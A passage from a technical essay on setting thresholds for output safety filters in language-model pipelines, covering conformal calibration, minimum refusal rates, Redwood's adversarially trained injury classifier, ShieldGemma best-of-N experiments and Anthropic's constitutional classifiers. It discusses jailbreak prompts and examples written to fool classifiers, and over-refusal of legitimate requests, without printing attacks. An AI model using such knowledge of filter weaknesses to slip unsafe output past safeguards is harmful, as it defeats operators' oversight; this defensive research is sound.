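The first step in the remedy is to treat each prompt as one calibration example. For each of n prompts, the operator draws N candidates, applies the filter and the ranking at every threshold, and records whether the system would return an unsafe output. The prompts need to be exchangeable with those in deployment, but the system's choice among the candidates for one prompt can depend on all of them in any way.

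Emmenegger and colleagues restore monotonicity with what they call a monotone envelope, which replaces a prompt's loss at each b with the highest loss at that b or any stricter one. In the example above, the loss at b = 0.95 becomes 1 because a stricter threshold would return B, and it stays at 1 until b exceeds 0.98. The new losses never rise as b gets stricter, so the operator can use them in the usual formula. The guarantee also covers the real loss, because it is never higher than the envelope.

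The experiments used prompts for biographies of 682 people and 500 mathematics problems, with 20 outputs per prompt. Error rates stayed within the target at every level, and the envelope made the thresholds only slightly stricter than necessary. The theorem and experiments cover picking an accepted output at random, with a fixed chance of abstaining. The argument also works for reward ranking, since it requires only exchangeable prompts and a bounded loss for each prompt. But with ranking, one badly placed unsafe output can switch a prompt's loss from 0 to 1, so the envelope could make the thresholds stricter than it did in the experiments.

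The operator needs to label only the candidates that could be returned at some threshold. As b rises, the returned output changes only when the filter removes the current one, so a candidate can be returned only if no other candidate has both a higher safety score and a higher reward. If the two scores are unrelated, about six of 256 candidates meet this condition on average. If candidates with high rewards tend to have low safety scores, more of them will need labels.

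Testing thresholds one at a time does not require monotonicity. Kotte's version starts with the strictest threshold and moves towards more lenient ones. At each step, it computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answered requests. It stops the first time this limit exceeds the target and keeps the last threshold that passed. The procedure can select a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, so the chance of a mistake is at most the error allowed for a single test.

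This guarantee is stronger than the basic conformal method's. It limits the error rate among answered requests, so refusals can't lower the rate by counting as non-errors. It also holds with a stated confidence, not just on average over calibration sets.

When errors are rare, the choice of confidence limit greatly affects how much calibration data is needed. Suppose the target is 1%, the allowed chance of a mistake is 10%, and no answer in the calibration data is unsafe. A threshold would then need about 15,000 answered prompts to pass with Kotte's simplest limit, about 700 with one that uses the observed variance, and 230 with an exact limit for yes-or-no outcomes. Starting with a threshold that almost no request passes is also a mistake, because the first test will fail for lack of data and the procedure will stop.

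Kotte tried three such limits on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, for tasks such as extracting names from text. At strict targets, the simplest limit certified a threshold for 51 of them and the best limit for 80. These numbers were low mainly because the models made errors far more often than the targets allowed, which no calibration method can fix without many refusals.

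### The minimum refusal rate

If a system's answers would be unsafe at a rate μ without any refusals, and the operator wants at most a share α of the answers it does give to be unsafe, then

refusal rate ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

To derive the limit, suppose a perfect filter refuses only requests with unsafe answers, and let r be the share of requests it refuses. Refused unsafe answers make up at most r of all answers, and unsafe answers that get through make up at most α(1 − r). The total unsafe share μ is therefore at most r + α(1 − r), which gives r ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

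In Kotte's example, a model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from news text with an error rate of 24%. To reduce the error rate to 10% on the inputs it answers, it has to abstain on at least 0.14/0.9, or 15.6%, of all inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters has an error rate of 42% and must abstain on at least 35.6% for the same target.

When the system draws several outputs, the right value of μ depends on whether it can pass over unsafe outputs in favour of safe ones. If it picks one output first and then only decides whether to show it, μ is the unsafe share of the picked outputs. For one draw on the jailbreak, μ is 60%, and a target of 1% requires refusing at least 59.6% of requests. If the system can instead pick a safe output whenever there is one, it needs to refuse only when all N outputs are unsafe, and μ is the share of requests for which that happens. With four independent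 draws on the jailbreak, μ is 0.6 to the power 4, or 13%, and the minimum refusal rate falls to 12.1%.

Drawing more samples can't help with prompts that the model never answers safely. If these make up 5% of requests, μ never falls below 5%, and meeting a target of 1% always requires refusing at least 4% of requests.

Real filters refuse far more than the minimum because their scores don't put every unsafe output below every safe one. In the table for N = 4 below, the filter refuses 46% of jailbreak requests at the threshold with an FNR of 0.1%, and 0.34% of its answers are unsafe. The minimum refusal rate for that unsafe share is 12.7%.

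### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was one of the first attempts to push such a filter to very low error rates. A small language model added a sentence to a piece of fan fiction, and a classifier rejected any sentence in which a character seemed to be injured. The system used no reward model and redrew until a sentence passed, up to 100 times.

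Ziegler and colleagues chose the threshold by its effect on quality. Human raters compared pairs of unfiltered sentences, and the researchers used these comparisons to estimate how often readers would prefer the filtered system at each possible threshold. A rate of 50% would mean that filtering made no difference. The researchers took the strictest threshold that kept the lower confidence limit on this rate above 48%. For four versions of the classifier, this allowed an estimated chance of injury of only 0.17% to 0.21%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.998.

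| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an injury | 2.4% | 0.002% to 0.005% |
| Raters' preference against an unfiltered sentence | 50% | 49.2% to 49.6% |
| Safe sentences rejected | None | 24.5% to 27.8% |
| Prompts with no accepted sentence | None | 3 to 13 in 5,000 |

Rejecting a quarter of safe sentences barely reduced quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways. The same threshold would reduce quality more on tasks where the best answers resemble unsafe ones.

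Prompts also differ widely around these averages. The classifiers rejected about 30% of randomly chosen sentences but 50% to 60% of those sampled while the system was running, because violent scenes took many more attempts. Counting misses among the accepted test sentences would therefore give such scenes too little weight. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each prompt by the inverse of its pass rate.

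The low rates after filtering are estimated from only two or three misses per classifier among 2,447 sentences labelled as injuries. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because one undetected miss on a violent prompt could raise the estimate substantially. They reread the four sentences that at least one classifier missed and judged only one to be clearly an injury. At such low rates, disagreement about labels matters as much as the classifier's mistakes.

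Three of the four classifiers were trained on examples that people wrote to fool earlier versions. People took about twice as long to fool the final version as the first, but the failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change. Testing only on ordinary prompts would not have shown the improvement.

### Refusals and unsafe selections as N grows

When Wachi and colleagues repeated the experiment with ShieldGemma, they kept the threshold fixed and raised N from 1 to 256. Refusals fell from 14.2% of requests to 1.3%, while the share of answers that were unsafe rose from 12.1% to 14.8%.

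As shares of all requests, the outcomes were:

| N | Refused | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | 75.4% | 10.4% |
| 256 | 1.3% | 84.2% | 14.6% |

The larger N adds 8.8 percentage points of safe answers and 4.2 points of unsafe ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm of an unsafe answer is less than about 2.1 times the value of a safe one. Every prompt was a harmful request, so many of the safe answers were probably refusals in the model's own words, which are worth little more than a refusal by the system. For almost any realistic value of H, drawing 256 candidates made this pipeline worse.

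Wachi and colleagues used a single threshold for each filter, so their results don't show whether a stricter b would have made the larger N worthwhile.

### Refusal rates of deployed classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers added few refusals on ordinary traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs to block information about chemical weapons. On real traffic to Claude.ai, the share of refused requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype that prioritized robustness refused substantially more often.

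An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a legitimate question about advanced chemistry, and the filter wrongly refuses half of these. This adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, which an operator would hardly notice. Loosening b for everyone would help these users, but an exception for verified researchers would help them while letting through fewer unsafe outputs in other traffic.

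The output classifier estimates the danger after every token and stops the output as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold b. A long safe answer has more chances to be stopped by mistake than a short one. An operator should therefore calibrate b on the highest estimate in each output, using outputs as long as those in deployment.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the refusal rates of an implementation of the earlier two-classifier design and three newer systems during the first week of live traffic. It describes the production-grade system's rate as acceptable. Refusal rates are easy to collect because the operator only has to count refusals. But they include correct refusals, and traffic can change from week to week, so a lower rate may reflect fewer harmful requests instead of a better classifier. The refusal rate also does not measure how many unsafe outputs pass.

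### A procedure for setting b

The theoretical bounds on regret can't choose the threshold, because they pull b in opposite directions and depend only on average errors. An operator can instead measure the trade-off directly:

1. Fix the values of a safe answer, a refusal and an unsafe output for the deployment, and choose N from the computing budget.
2. Collect held-out prompts of every important type, including jailbreaks and legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.
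3. Draw N candidates for each prompt and save their safety and reward scores. With these, the operator can work out what the system would return at any b without generating anything new.
4. Label every candidate that would be returned at some threshold.
5. Plot refusals against unsafe selections as b changes, with a separate curve for each type of prompt.
6. Weight the types by their expected share of traffic and choose the b with the highest average value.
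7. Check the chosen b on fresh prompts. If the operator needs a formal guarantee, the monotone envelope or the sequence of tests can provide one.

The bell-curve example shows what such a sweep might look like. Here N is 4, the system picks at random among accepted outputs, H is 99, and one prompt in 100 is the jailbreak.

| FNR at this b | Medical: refused | Medical: unsafe | Jailbreak: refused | Jailbreak: unsafe | Average value |
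|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | 0.21% | 10% | 12.3% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 14% | 6.6% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.03% | 25% | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.004% | 46% | 0.18% | 0.88 |

The third threshold is the best of the four. On the jailbreak alone, it is worse than always refusing, because the harm from the 1.5% of unsafe outputs exceeds the value of all the safe ones. If another classifier could recognise jailbreak prompts, the operator could apply the strictest threshold to them and keep the third for all other prompts.

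The best threshold also depends on the share of prompts that are jailbreaks. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, the average value would fall to 0.79 at the third threshold and 0.83 at the fourth, so the strictest filter would become the best. An operator who expects attacks should check how the best threshold changes with this share before choosing b.

Trying a smaller N also takes little extra compute, because any subset of the saved candidates is a valid smaller sample. b and N can then be chosen together in steps 5 and 6. This helps when the reward model might score missed outputs above safe ones, because drawing fewer candidates may then be best.

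A new generator, reward model, value of N or kind of input requires a new sweep. The same b can miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes. Replacing Beaver with Skywork roughly halved the unsafe selections with the filter unchanged. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where errors were more common than the target rate, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

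Between sweeps, the operator can monitor refusals by prompt type without safety labels. A sudden rise suggests that users are sending different prompts or that the generator has become less safe. A fall could mean that outputs have become safer or that more unsafe ones are passing, and the operator can tell which only with fresh labels on the returned outputs.
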